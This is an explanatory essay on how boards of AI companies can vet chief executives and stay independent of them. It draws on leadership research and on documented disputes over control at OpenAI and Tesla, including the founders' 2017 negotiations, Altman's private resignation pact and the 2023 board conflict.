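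*Personality and leadership* (Javalagi, Newman and Li, 2024) drew on 116 samples and 42,487 people to study what makes leaders effective. It found that honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed, predicted effectiveness even after accounting for the five standard personality traits. On average, then, a board that insists on honesty does not have to accept a less competent leader.

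### Charisma is a skill

Weber defined charisma by what followers believe about a leader, and modern researchers study the techniques that produce that belief. John Antonakis and his co-authors count twelve, including metaphors, rhetorical questions, stories, sharp contrasts, statements of moral conviction and an animated voice. In *Virtual charismatic leadership and signaling theory*, Ernst, Banks and colleagues describe these tactics as skills people can learn. Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti had tested this in *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011) by randomly assigning 34 middle managers to receive charisma training or no training. Three months later, colleagues rated the trained managers as more charismatic.

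The techniques also get people to work harder. *Just Words?*, by Antonakis, D'Adda and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which temporary workers stuffed envelopes for a children's hospital appeal in Birmingham. An actor gave each group either a plain short talk or a charismatic one of the same length and with much the same content. Workers who heard the charismatic talk produced about 17% more than those who heard the plain one, roughly the same gain as paying workers by output. In laboratory games in which players decide how much to give to a common fund, charismatic speeches raised contributions by up to 19%, though the effect varied with the social setting.

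Later attempts to repeat the result suggest that the audience matters. *Effects of charismatic leadership and rewards on individual performance* (2020) reports one attempt on video with 118 people, which found no effect of charisma. A second attempt, with 274 people and a charity closer to the participants' own culture, did find an effect. AI researchers who joined a company because they believe in its mission are presumably a receptive audience.

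A moving presentation is evidence that a candidate can speak well, which is useful because a chief executive has to motivate staff and raise money. Honest leaders can use the same techniques, but the actor in Birmingham didn't need to believe his speech to deliver it, so directors should judge a candidate's honesty on other evidence.

### The search for a corporate saviour

Rakesh Khurana, a sociologist then at Harvard Business School, showed how boards hand power to chief executives when they choose them for their charisma. For *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002), he studied the hiring and firing of chief executives at more than 850 large American companies and interviewed directors, executives and headhunters.

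In his account, when a company does badly, investors and the press blame the person at the top. The board dismisses the chief executive and looks for a successor whom the stock market will welcome. Directors draw up a short list, mainly of people they already know of, who tend to run well-regarded companies or to be next in line at one. Headhunters mostly carry messages and keep the talks confidential, and they add few new names. Because the directors have made the list so short, suitable candidates look scarce, and the favourite can demand high pay and broad authority. Once the board has presented this person as the company's rescuer, its members would embarrass themselves by questioning the choice.

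The later steps are the most directly relevant to capture. The new chief executive doesn't need to deceive anyone, because the directors have persuaded themselves to give up their authority before the chief executive starts work.

Khurana's evidence is limited to large public companies in the 1980s and 1990s, and he was most interested in outsiders, whereas founders whom no search committee picked run many of the leading AI companies. In one of his main examples, Bank One hired Jamie Dimon in 2000 amid this sort of excitement, and Dimon went on to run JPMorgan Chase successfully for many years. Khurana did not argue that charismatic hires always fail, but the case shows that an irrational search can end in a good appointment. His point about scarcity holds up better, because directors who believe that only one person alive can lead the company will give that person almost anything, and a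 founder can benefit from that belief as easily as an outsider can.

### Whether malevolent people seek power

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who research ways to prevent very large-scale suffering, argue in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020) that people high in narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism are over-represented among those who seek and gain power. Such people want power more than most, and have fewer scruples about how they get it. Althaus and Baumann cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. They worry most about those who can control their impulses and hide their intentions, since reckless people tend to give themselves away. Among other remedies, they propose developing tests that cannot be faked and using them on people who might come to control powerful AI.

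Research on managers supports the claim that malevolent people are over-represented among leaders, but it does not support a large effect. Small advantages can add up, because a person usually wins several promotions on the way to the top. Suppose that each of five promotions favours malevolent people by 10%. Their share would then grow by a factor of about 1.6 (1.1⁵). If they made up 1% of the original pool, they would make up roughly 1.6% of those at the top, so more than 98 leaders in 100 would still not be malevolent.

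Althaus and Baumann could fairly reply that we can learn little about the few people ruthless enough to become dictators from studies of students and middle managers. Their case also depends more on how much damage one such person could do than on how many there are. That is a good reason for an AI company to put strong checks on whoever leads it, but not for directors to suspect a particular candidate. A clean test result should not reassure anyone very much, because the people Althaus and Baumann fear most are good at hiding what they are like.

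### How often a personality test would be wrong

In a hypothetical group of 200 finalists for senior jobs at many companies, 10 would go on to deceive their boards about something serious. A personality test flags half of those 10 and a fifth of the others. These invented figures give a correlation of about .16 between the flag and later deceit, the same strength as the link between narcissism and being picked as a leader.

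| Test result | Would deceive the board | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 38 | 43 |
| Passed | 5 | 152 | 157 |

The test flags 43 people and is wrong about 38 of them, or 88%. It also passes half of the deceivers. A randomly chosen finalist has a 5% chance of being a deceiver, and a finalist who passes the test still has about a 3% chance. A board that rejected everyone with a flag would lose a fifth of its honest candidates for very little extra safety.

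Results would probably be worse in real hiring, because someone competing for a job worth millions of dollars can guess which answers look good or pay a coach to help. Commentators who diagnose a chief executive from interviews and social media posts have even less evidence. A director who repeats such a diagnosis in a boardroom will lose the argument and perhaps face a defamation claim.

Suppose the same boards instead asked former colleagues for specific incidents of deceit and checked what they heard. If they found serious concerns about 7 of the 10 deceivers and 10 of the other 190, 7 of the 17 warnings would be right. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how accurate such enquiries are for chief executives. Unlike a high score on a narcissism scale, an alleged incident is something directors can investigate and the candidate can answer.

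### A vetting procedure

The search committee should agree on the procedure before it has a favourite, and apply it to internal candidates as well. Each finalist should give written consent to the enquiries, partly because the law may require it.

1. **Use structured interviews.** Ask every candidate the same questions and score each answer against written criteria before the interviewers compare notes. Ask about things that happened, such as the last time the candidate gave a board bad news, how long they had known it, and what the directors did next. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) put the correlation with later job performance at .42 for structured interviews and .19 for unstructured ones, though few of the underlying studies involved chief executives.
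2. **Find referees whom the candidate did not name.** Use old organisation charts to identify six to eight people who reported to the candidate, including some who left early. Add two or three former directors or bosses. Ask for dates and documents, and ask whether the person would work for the candidate again.
3. **Compare promises with outcomes.** List about ten commitments that the candidate made to directors, investors or regulators, with dates, and find out what happened. A missed forecast proves little, because most ambitious plans slip. Pay more attention to when the candidate realised it would be missed and when they told the people relying on it.
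4. **Get outside interests in writing.** The list should cover shareholdings, loans, board seats, other jobs, close relatives' interests, and stakes in suppliers or competitors. Update it every year, and make a deliberate omission grounds for dismissal in the contract.
5. **Let the candidate reply.** Put every serious concern to them, and keep a record of the concern, the reply and the committee's reasons for its decision.

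Subordinates do not always see what a boss sees, so the advice to speak to them needs some care. Marbut told Dolan that peers and supervisors often have no idea how badly the worst Machiavellian leaders treat their staff. With narcissism, supervisors can be the ones who notice a problem that subordinates miss. *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes in Organizations* describes a study of 154 managers in which supervisors rated narcissists lower on integrity and on dealing with people, while subordinates' ratings showed no such link. The committee should therefore speak to people above and below the candidate, and give more weight to what they witnessed than to how warmly they speak of the candidate.

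Marbut thinks interviews with subordinates help only if they come with an absolute guarantee of anonymity. That guarantee is hard to reconcile with a fair hearing, since a candidate may recognise the source from the details. As a compromise, an outside lawyer could hold the names and look for a second witness or documentary evidence. The lawyer can then put the substance of the complaint to the candidate without saying who made it. If nothing else supports the complaint and the source won't let the lawyer raise it, the committee should not count it against the candidate. Former staff may also have signed confidentiality agreements, so the committee should ask the candidate and the old employer to release them from these.

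These checks might take two or three weeks, which is short for an appointment that could last a decade. Founders usually aren't vetted because they were there before the board, but investors can run the checks before they put in money, and directors can run them when a founder asks for more votes or a longer contract. Anyone who appoints directors, as Anthropic's trustees do, can use the same steps on candidates.

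### How Altman left Y Combinator

Such enquiries would have to clarify departures like Sam Altman's from the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Paul Graham, one of its co-founders, chose Altman to run it in 2014. Altman left in 2019 and became OpenAI's chief executive.

In November 2023, the Washington Post reported that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to tell Altman to leave Y Combinator. Unnamed sources told the paper that Altman had neglected the incubator for his own projects, especially OpenAI. The following month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had announced on Y Combinator's website that he would become its chairman, without the partners' agreement. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman as an OpenAI director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Y Combinator had fired him and kept it quiet. Toner had an interest in showing that another organisation had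 lost confidence in him before OpenAI did.

Graham denied it within days. By his account, Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a commercial subsidiary with Altman as chief executive, Jessica Livingston told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else if he was going to work on OpenAI full-time, and Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. Graham and Livingston also have a stake in how these events are seen. They are married and founded Y Combinator together, Graham had picked Altman to run it, and Livingston was one of OpenAI's first donors.

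In all the accounts, Altman was dividing his time between two organisations, and Graham agrees that Y Combinator raised the matter with him. The accounts differ on whether he had a real choice and whether the partners had lost trust in him. People in the same meeting could honestly remember it differently, some as a dismissal and others as a friendly ultimatum.

Y Combinator published the news of Altman's move on 8 March 2019, three days before OpenAI publicly announced its commercial arm. Graham may have meant that Altman had told them about the plan privately, which would be unremarkable, and a careful interviewer would ask him. The interviewer would also ask Livingston what she said and when, speak to two or three partners whom Altman had not suggested, and find out who approved the announcement about the chairmanship. Altman could then give his own version and list the investments he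 had held in Y Combinator's companies.

Even if the harshest reports are accurate, they describe a man who had too many jobs and announced a new title too early. They do not prove that he would mislead a board. Insiders at OpenAI complained later, and their complaints need their own evidence. But OpenAI's directors could have made these calls in 2019, when memories were fresh and nobody involved had a public position to defend.

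## Dividing control when a company is founded

A power struggle among OpenAI's founders in 2017 led to Altman becoming its chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Many start-ups choose their leaders similarly, through private bargaining before they have a board strong enough to decide. Founders then judge terms that they personally stand to gain from, and often nobody in the negotiations represents only the company or its mission.

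The contest is unusually well documented because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages from the time, which are better evidence than their jury testimony in spring 2026. But the two sides chose which messages to publicise, and both have a lot at stake: Musk controls a rival AI company, and Brockman's OpenAI stock is worth about $30 billion, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

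### What Musk asked for

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever took part in the talks. OpenAI was a nonprofit that relied largely on Musk's donations. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that OpenAI might need up to $10 billion of hardware to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reasons at least as well as people do. The four began planning a company that could take investors' money.

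According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and the chief executive's job. Altman testified that Musk first suggested 90% of the shares and later asked for less, but always for a majority, DW reported. By early September, Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, were putting the figure at 50% to 60% in their messages.

Musk told the court that it made sense for him to have initial control because he was "providing almost all the money", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. Investors in ordinary start-ups often get such control. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in total, which was far less than the $1 billion he had pledged but still most of the money it had.

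After talking to Sutskever and Brockman in late August, Zilis told Musk that they would probably accept him having near-full control if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. In return, they wanted an "ironclad" agreement that he would hold only minority control after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

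On 13 September Musk proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors through his preferred shares. The holders of common stock would elect three more, in practice Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members. Each new director would need the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

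| Directors on the board | Share of votes held by Musk's four | Votes needed to admit another director | Could Musk's four refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 | Yes |
| 12 | 33% | 11 | Yes |
| 16 | 25% | 15 | Yes |

On these terms, Musk's majority would have ended only when his own appointees let in enough new directors. Any two of the other founders could also have blocked a new director, but that would have preserved his majority. Musk sketched the plan late at night and said he was tired, so he may not have noticed this problem, and lawyers might have fixed it later.

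Musk testified that he always meant his control to be temporary. Altman said that Musk would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Both could be true, since people often intend to give something up but refuse to be bound to do it. Altman also testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

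Musk offered Tesla as a precedent. He told the court that he had started with a majority stake there and now held about 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). But he has been Tesla's chief executive since 2008, so the example shows that a founder can keep his job even after his shareholding shrinks substantially.

### The letter of 20 September

According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, on 15 September 2017 as the proposed new home for OpenAI's work. Sutskever and Brockman were close to making a final commitment. Five days later they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", saying they had made a mistake.

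They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but they had concluded from the negotiation that it mattered a great deal to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would change his mind about sharing power once the company made real progress.

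Musk had apparently argued that the others' greatest power was their ability to leave. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, arguing that a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. This is a good reason not to rely on resignations as a check. The threat to leave is strongest in the early years, when control of the company is worth least, and someone who has already secured control may be happy to see critics go.

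Their doubts about Altman were different. They praised his judgement on questions of structure and said that he had held firm on long-term control when they had not. They did not accuse him of a particular lie, but they couldn't fully trust him because they did not understand what he wanted. "Your stated reasons have changed", they wrote of his wish to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

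They also admitted that they had kept quiet because they feared losing their partners, and that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had made them less inclined to challenge the control terms. The only people who could refuse Musk were about to become his shareholders and employees, and they nearly agreed to his terms.

Musk replied nine minutes later, calling the email the final straw. He said the others could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Two days later, he told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and needed ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

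At the trial, Musk said his co-founders had gone back on their agreement and really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and might have been expected to support him, but she testified that the four founders never all agreed on any of the options, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. Her account fits the emails better, though Musk could reasonably have thought he was days from a deal.

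### Money, Tesla and Musk's departure

Musk could apply pressure because OpenAI depended on his money. In an earlier post, OpenAI said that he withheld funding midway through the talks and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. Brockman testified that Musk stopped paying to make the others accept his terms. Musk said he stopped because he was losing confidence in the team. He kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, which suggests that he was not simply trying to deprive it of money.

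In October, Zilis passed on Musk's conditions for committing to the nonprofit. These included letting Musk fill two more board seats and having the others promise to stay for a period, which Brockman put at two years, and not to recruit OpenAI's staff after they left. Brockman and Sutskever never agreed. They worried that the nonprofit could not raise enough money, and that they would be tied to it while Musk remained free to start a competitor.

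The others considered removing Musk too. In a journal entry from November 2017, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". Musk's lawyers used the journal as evidence that the founders had misled him. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published longer extracts, in which Brockman recorded Sutskever's view that it would be morally wrong to kick Musk out. Brockman wrote that turning the nonprofit into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says the founders never accepted Musk's terms and so did not deceive him, and that he knew they were still interested in a for-profit.

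Zilis testified that Musk then wanted to make OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary and that the other three refused, as Techzine's *Musk wanted Tesla to acquire OpenAI* reports. She also said that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" around late 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher Musk had hired from OpenAI for Tesla, suggested in an email that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". Musk forwarded the email and said Karpathy was exactly right.

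The commercial argument for merging with Tesla was serious. Karpathy pointed out that Google could spend far more than any charity, and OpenAI did later need billions of dollars from Microsoft. But a merger would have given Musk, as Tesla's chief executive, authority over the laboratory without anyone having to agree on who would sit on OpenAI's board. Tesla's directors would have overseen him on behalf of Tesla's shareholders, who had no particular reason to care about OpenAI's mission. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised this conflict in September, when they objected to buying a chip company through Tesla.

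Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He had told the others he would not keep his name on an organisation if people thought he had more influence over it than he did. OpenAI says he later turned down offers of equity in its commercial arm.

The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Musk sought control over the new company and that the other founders refused. In *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter otherwise harsh about Altman, thezvi also finds Altman's version of the break more accurate than Musk's. But Musk made his demands openly, so the other founders knew what they were refusing, while they were less open about an arrangement they made among themselves.

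### The private resignation pact

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Altman had made a secret deal with Brockman and Sutskever. In exchange for becoming chief executive, he agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. The board was later alarmed to find that he had in effect appointed his own "shadow board". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that the investigation also drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left to found rival companies.

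All three men confirmed to the magazine that the pact existed, but they described it differently. Altman objected to the suggestion that he had traded a promise for the title, and said he took the job only because he was asked to. Brockman called the arrangement informal. He said Altman volunteered to step down if the other two ever asked, and insisted over their objections because it was important to him. "It was purely altruistic," Brockman said. Brockman has worked with Altman for a decade and was his co-defendant, so he had reason to describe the pact favourably, but nothing in the magazine's account rules out his version.

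Even if Brockman is right, the promise would have weakened the board, because directors can't properly oversee a chief executive unless they know who else can make him leave. Two senior colleagues could have asked Altman to resign for their own reasons, and the directors would have found out when they needed a successor. Altman would also have had a reason to keep those two people content, even when the board wanted something else. A director who asked Brockman or Sutskever for a candid opinion of Altman would not have known that the person answering had a private say in whether Altman kept his job.

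The pact was a poor safeguard for Brockman and Sutskever as well. An informal promise to resign is hard to enforce, and this one required both men to agree. When Sutskever turned against Altman in 2023, Brockman took Altman's side, so the two could not invoke it. If the three had told the board at the start, the directors could have rejected the pact or made it a formal rule with a procedure. The promise might have been a sensible check on a new chief executive if the board had known about it.

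### Musk and Eberhard at Tesla

Tesla's board removed the company's founding chief executive while its main investor was chairman. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded the company in 2003. Elon Musk led its first large funding round the following year and became chairman. In August 2007 the board replaced Eberhard with an interim chief executive, and he left the company soon afterwards. Two people held the job after Eberhard before Musk took it himself in October 2008.

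Musk says that Eberhard managed the company badly and misled the board about how much its first car, the Roadster, would cost to build. Eberhard sued him in 2009, claiming that Musk had forced him out and then written him out of the company's history. He also blamed Musk's demands for design changes for much of the delay and expense. They settled that year, so no court decided whose account was right. The settlement allowed five people, including both of them, to call themselves founders.

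If Musk's account is correct, the board did its job by removing an executive who had given it bad information. If Eberhard's is correct, Musk helped cause the problems as chairman and then took part in judging the man he blamed for them. Both accounts could be partly true. Musk became CEO more than a year after Eberhard's removal, and Tesla nearly ran out of money in between, so the sequence is weak evidence that he removed Eberhard to get the job.

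Either way, Eberhard had the title without enough votes to protect it. Musk had been in a similar position in 2000, when the board of X.com, the company that became PayPal, replaced him as chief executive. OpenAI says he told his co-founders in 2017 that he needed full control because not having it had hurt him in the past.

### How often founders lose the top job

Eberhard's experience was common. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). Half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Four in five of those who gave up the post did so under pressure. Investors replaced founders more readily then than many do now, so these figures probably overstate the risk to the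 founder of a sought-after AI company.

Wasserman described founders as choosing between being rich and being king. Those who want a valuable company usually have to give investors and new managers some power, while those who insist on staying in charge tend to end up with a smaller company. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he found that start-ups whose founders kept control of the board or the chief executive's job were worth less on average. This is a correlation, and it may arise because founders of promising companies attract investors who demand more power.

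Michael Ewens and Matt Marx found in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018) that replacing founders improved start-ups' performance. A simple comparison suggests the opposite, because investors often remove founders when a company is already in trouble. To try to separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 American states made to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining competitors. These changes made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to how any one start-up was doing.

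The result applies best to companies where the supply of outside managers decided whether the founder stayed. It may not hold for an AI laboratory whose researchers would leave with the founder. Ewens and Marx also measured success as investors would, and a replacement who makes investors more money could be worse for a charitable mission. Still, their study gives directors a reason to doubt any founder who says the company cannot survive a change of leader.

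### Terms to settle at the start

Founders should agree on control before they know which of them will want to remove the others. A good agreement needs only a few pages, but a lawyer who represents the company should draft it, because each founder's own lawyer will protect that founder's interests. If the company has a charitable mission, at least one person who does not stand to receive shares should also take part.

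1. Write down who appoints and dismisses the chief executive, by what vote, and what happens in a tie. Then test the rules on the assumption that the founders have stopped speaking to each other. Musk's 2017 plan would have failed this test, because it depended on his directors voting away their own majority.
2. Ban undisclosed side agreements. Every founder and director could sign a statement such as: "I have no agreement or understanding, written or spoken, about anyone's appointment, resignation, removal or vote, except those listed here." They should renew it each year along with their list of outside interests, and the same penalty should apply to omissions. Nobody can stop friends from having an unspoken understanding, but after signing this they could not call a hidden promise informal and leave it at that.
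3. Set vesting and removal terms before the shares are worth much. Vesting means that founders earn their shares over time, commonly four years, and give up the unearned part if they leave. The agreement should also say whether a dismissed chief executive loses their board seat and how much severance they get. Generous severance is usually cheaper than a fight, provided that the person leaves without the votes to reverse the decision.
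4. Tie any extra control to an office, and give it an end date. A founder who gets additional votes for running the company should lose them on leaving the job. Musk's four seats would have come from his shares, so he could have kept them even if someone else became chief executive. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, lose their say over the founders' special share if they leave.

Tying control to an office makes the office more valuable and the contest for it more bitter. It also protects nobody if the chief executive chooses the directors who could dismiss them. The office's extra votes should therefore never count towards electing those directors.

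A funder may refuse all of this and take their money elsewhere, as Musk did. OpenAI's founders were able to turn him down partly because Hoffman paid the bills while they looked for other donors. Before negotiating over control, a young company should try to secure at least six months of funding from someone who isn't asking for control.

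## Keeping directors independent of the executive they oversee

An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no material financial tie to the company or its chief executive. A lawyer can check most of this with a questionnaire, but a director who passes may still admire the chief executive, owe them a favour or hope for an introduction to another board. An executive can build such ties without breaking any rule, and often without meaning any harm.

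### How an executive wins over an independent board

Chief executives can weaken a board's independence by influencing who joins it. Independent directors usually run the nominating committee, but the chief executive can suggest names, meet the finalists and say that one of them might be hard to work with. If this keeps the one likely critic off the board, the executive doesn't need to fill it with friends. American stock exchanges reduced executives' role in nominations in the early 2000s, but Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) point out in *Co-opted Boards* that chief executives still at least approve the list of candidates, and that shareholders almost always elect everyone on it.

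Many awkward candidates never get that far, because chief executives recommend their own subordinates for seats on other companies' boards. For *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) surveyed 1,012 senior managers at large and mid-sized American companies about how they treated their chief executive, then recorded who got a board seat over the next two years. A manager who challenged the chief executive's strategy once less in a year, paid two more compliments and did one more personal favour was 64% more likely to join a board on which that chief executive sat. This is a relative increase, and the chance of joining any particular board was presumably small to begin with. Managers who deferred to their own boss also tended to defer to the chief executive of the company whose board they joined.

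Flattery continues once directors are in place, and a more independent board seems to get more of it. *Board games* (Westphal, 1998) combined company records with a survey of chief executives and outside directors at 221 American companies. Where boards had become more independent of management, chief executives did more to flatter and persuade the directors. This offset the effect of greater independence on corporate strategy and executive pay. Some of the persuasion was probably good management, since an independent board asks for more explanation and should get it, but it is harder to justify compliments affecting the chief executive's pay.

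Westphal and Bednar (2008), in *The Pacification of Institutional Investors*, argue that chief executives also flatter and persuade fund managers whose funds hold shares in their companies, and that this deters the funds from using their votes to force changes.

The chief executive also has a large say in what the board discusses, when the papers arrive and who presents them. If directors receive 200 pages on Thursday evening about a supplier's offer that expires on Monday, and the vote is on Friday, they can refuse but are unlikely to. The presenters may also be loyal to the executive. American exchanges have required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors since 2004. Kim and Lu found that chief executives affected by this rule filled more of their senior management posts with people they had hired, promoted or worked with before. Those companies later made less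 profitable acquisition bids and had lower valuations.

Most chief executives talk to directors individually before a meeting, which is polite and saves time. But if the directors don't tell each other what they heard, an executive can use these conversations to control them. The executive can tell each director that the others have already agreed, so that each one gives way because they wrongly think they are outnumbered.

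A patient executive can also wait for critics to leave. According to Westphal and Stern, earlier research by Westphal and Khanna found that directors who helped to limit a chief executive's control got fewer invitations to informal meetings and fewer requests for advice from directors at other companies. Westphal and Stern's own study, *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)* (2007), covered 760 outside directors. A summary, *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* (2007), reports that 169 of them gained a seat within two years at a company where a fellow director was chief executive or helped choose nominees. A little extra flattery raised the chance of gaining such a seat by more than 70%. Giving management advice seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30%, while monitoring management lowered it. Women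 and members of ethnic minorities gained less from flattery and lost more by monitoring.

These surveys are about 20 years old or older, and they cannot prove that flattery caused the appointments, because agreeable people may have other qualities that boards want. Still, they are a reason to ask a candidate which other boards they hope to join and who could help them get there.

### Measuring co-option at OpenAI

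Coles and colleagues devised a measure called co-option, which is the share of a board's directors who joined after the chief executive took office. They calculated it for about 1,500 large, mid-sized and small listed American companies between 1996 and 2010. The average was 47%, even though 69% of the directors counted as independent.

On a board with average co-option (the share of directors who joined under the chief executive), a chief executive became noticeably more likely to lose the job when the company's shares did badly. This link was only about a third as strong when co-option was one standard deviation higher, at about 79%, and it almost disappeared when every director had joined under the chief executive. The proportion of independent directors made no detectable difference. Pay and capital spending also rose with co-option. The independent directors who made boards stricter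 were those who had joined before the chief executive.

The study has weaknesses. It treats every chief executive who left before 60 as forced out, though some must have wanted to go. It also shows more dismissals overall when co-option was high, possibly because executives are dismissed at the end of their time in office, when most directors have joined since they took the job. To get closer to cause and effect, Coles and colleagues looked at companies that had to add independent directors under the new exchange rules, which raised co-option for reasons unrelated to performance. Those results mostly agreed with the rest.

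Boards can also become friendly for a more innocent reason. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019), which uses records from 1920 to 2011, found that boards became less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, especially after good results. Directors may reasonably watch a proven executive less closely, but this becomes a problem if the executive's performance later declines and nobody left on the board is used to asking questions.

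For OpenAI, the calculation starts in 2019, when Altman became chief executive. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight foundation directors at the time of the October 2025 recapitalisation, which turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation: Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. In 2026 the foundation added Nubank founder David Vélez and BNY head Robin Vince to both its own board and the company's. Christiano then joined only the foundation's board. Kolter and Christiano do not vote on the company's board, which leaves it with nine members. Apart from Altman, only D'Angelo was a director before 2019.

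| Board | Directors | Joined after Altman became chief executive | Co-option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, early November 2023 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Nonprofit, just after Altman's return | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Company, after the 2026 appointments | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Foundation, after the 2026 appointments | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |

The company's score of 0.78 is about one standard deviation above the average in Coles and colleagues' sample. Counting Altman's term from his return in November 2023 would exclude Taylor, who joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and lower the score to 0.67 (6 out of 9).

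The score reflects only when directors joined, so it can badly mislead about individuals. The one co-opted director in early November 2023 was Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman a few days later. Altman had no seat on the board when NTD reported in 2024 that he, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman were joining it. The score is even less useful for founders. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive from the start, so all the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected count as co-opted, even though the trustees chose them and Amodei did not. Directors should therefore record when each of their colleagues joined, who proposed them and who could have refused them.

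### Empty seats and a research paper at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit had nine directors at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left by the summer. Altman said at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Zilis resigned shortly before Musk announced his own AI company (Lopatto, 2026). Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The other three were D'Angelo, Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

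That November, The New York Times reported that the directors had disagreed for months about whom to appoint. If the six split evenly, no candidate could get the four votes needed for a majority. Any new director might have given one side control, so each side could prefer a vacancy to the other's candidate, and the seats could stay empty without either side acting in bad faith.

A single vacancy can help a chief executive by making a tied vote possible, but the loss of three directors probably hurt Altman, because his critics needed four votes on a board of six instead of five on a full board of nine. Sutskever testified, Bloomberg reported, that he had thought about his concerns for around a year before the board acted. In an earlier deposition, he said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

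In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues at Georgetown University published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. It contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its Claude model, and suggested that the release of ChatGPT had spurred other companies to cut corners. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to Toner and told colleagues that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He wrote that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended *Decoding Intentions* as an academic paper.

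Altman had a fair point, since outsiders could easily mistake a director's published criticism for inside knowledge. A board can reasonably ask its members to show each other such papers before publication. But Toner's duty was to the nonprofit's charitable purpose, which did not require her to promote the company's products. The matter belonged in a board meeting with Toner present.

Instead, the directors heard about it in separate conversations. The New York Times later reported, citing people with knowledge of the calls, that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she said this was false. An OpenAI spokeswoman said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. Someone familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker's Charles Duhigg that Altman had been ham-fisted in trying to get a director removed but had not tried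 to manipulate the board.

McCauley's opinion mattered because, if removing Toner took a simple majority, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have needed one more vote, which could have been hers. The three, all employees, would then have made up a majority of the five remaining directors.

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast that Altman could always come up with "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" for the board's concerns, and that after years of this the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Toner is not a neutral witness, because Altman had wanted her removed. No public record shows who remembered the conversations correctly, but the directors found out that the two accounts conflicted because they telephoned each other.

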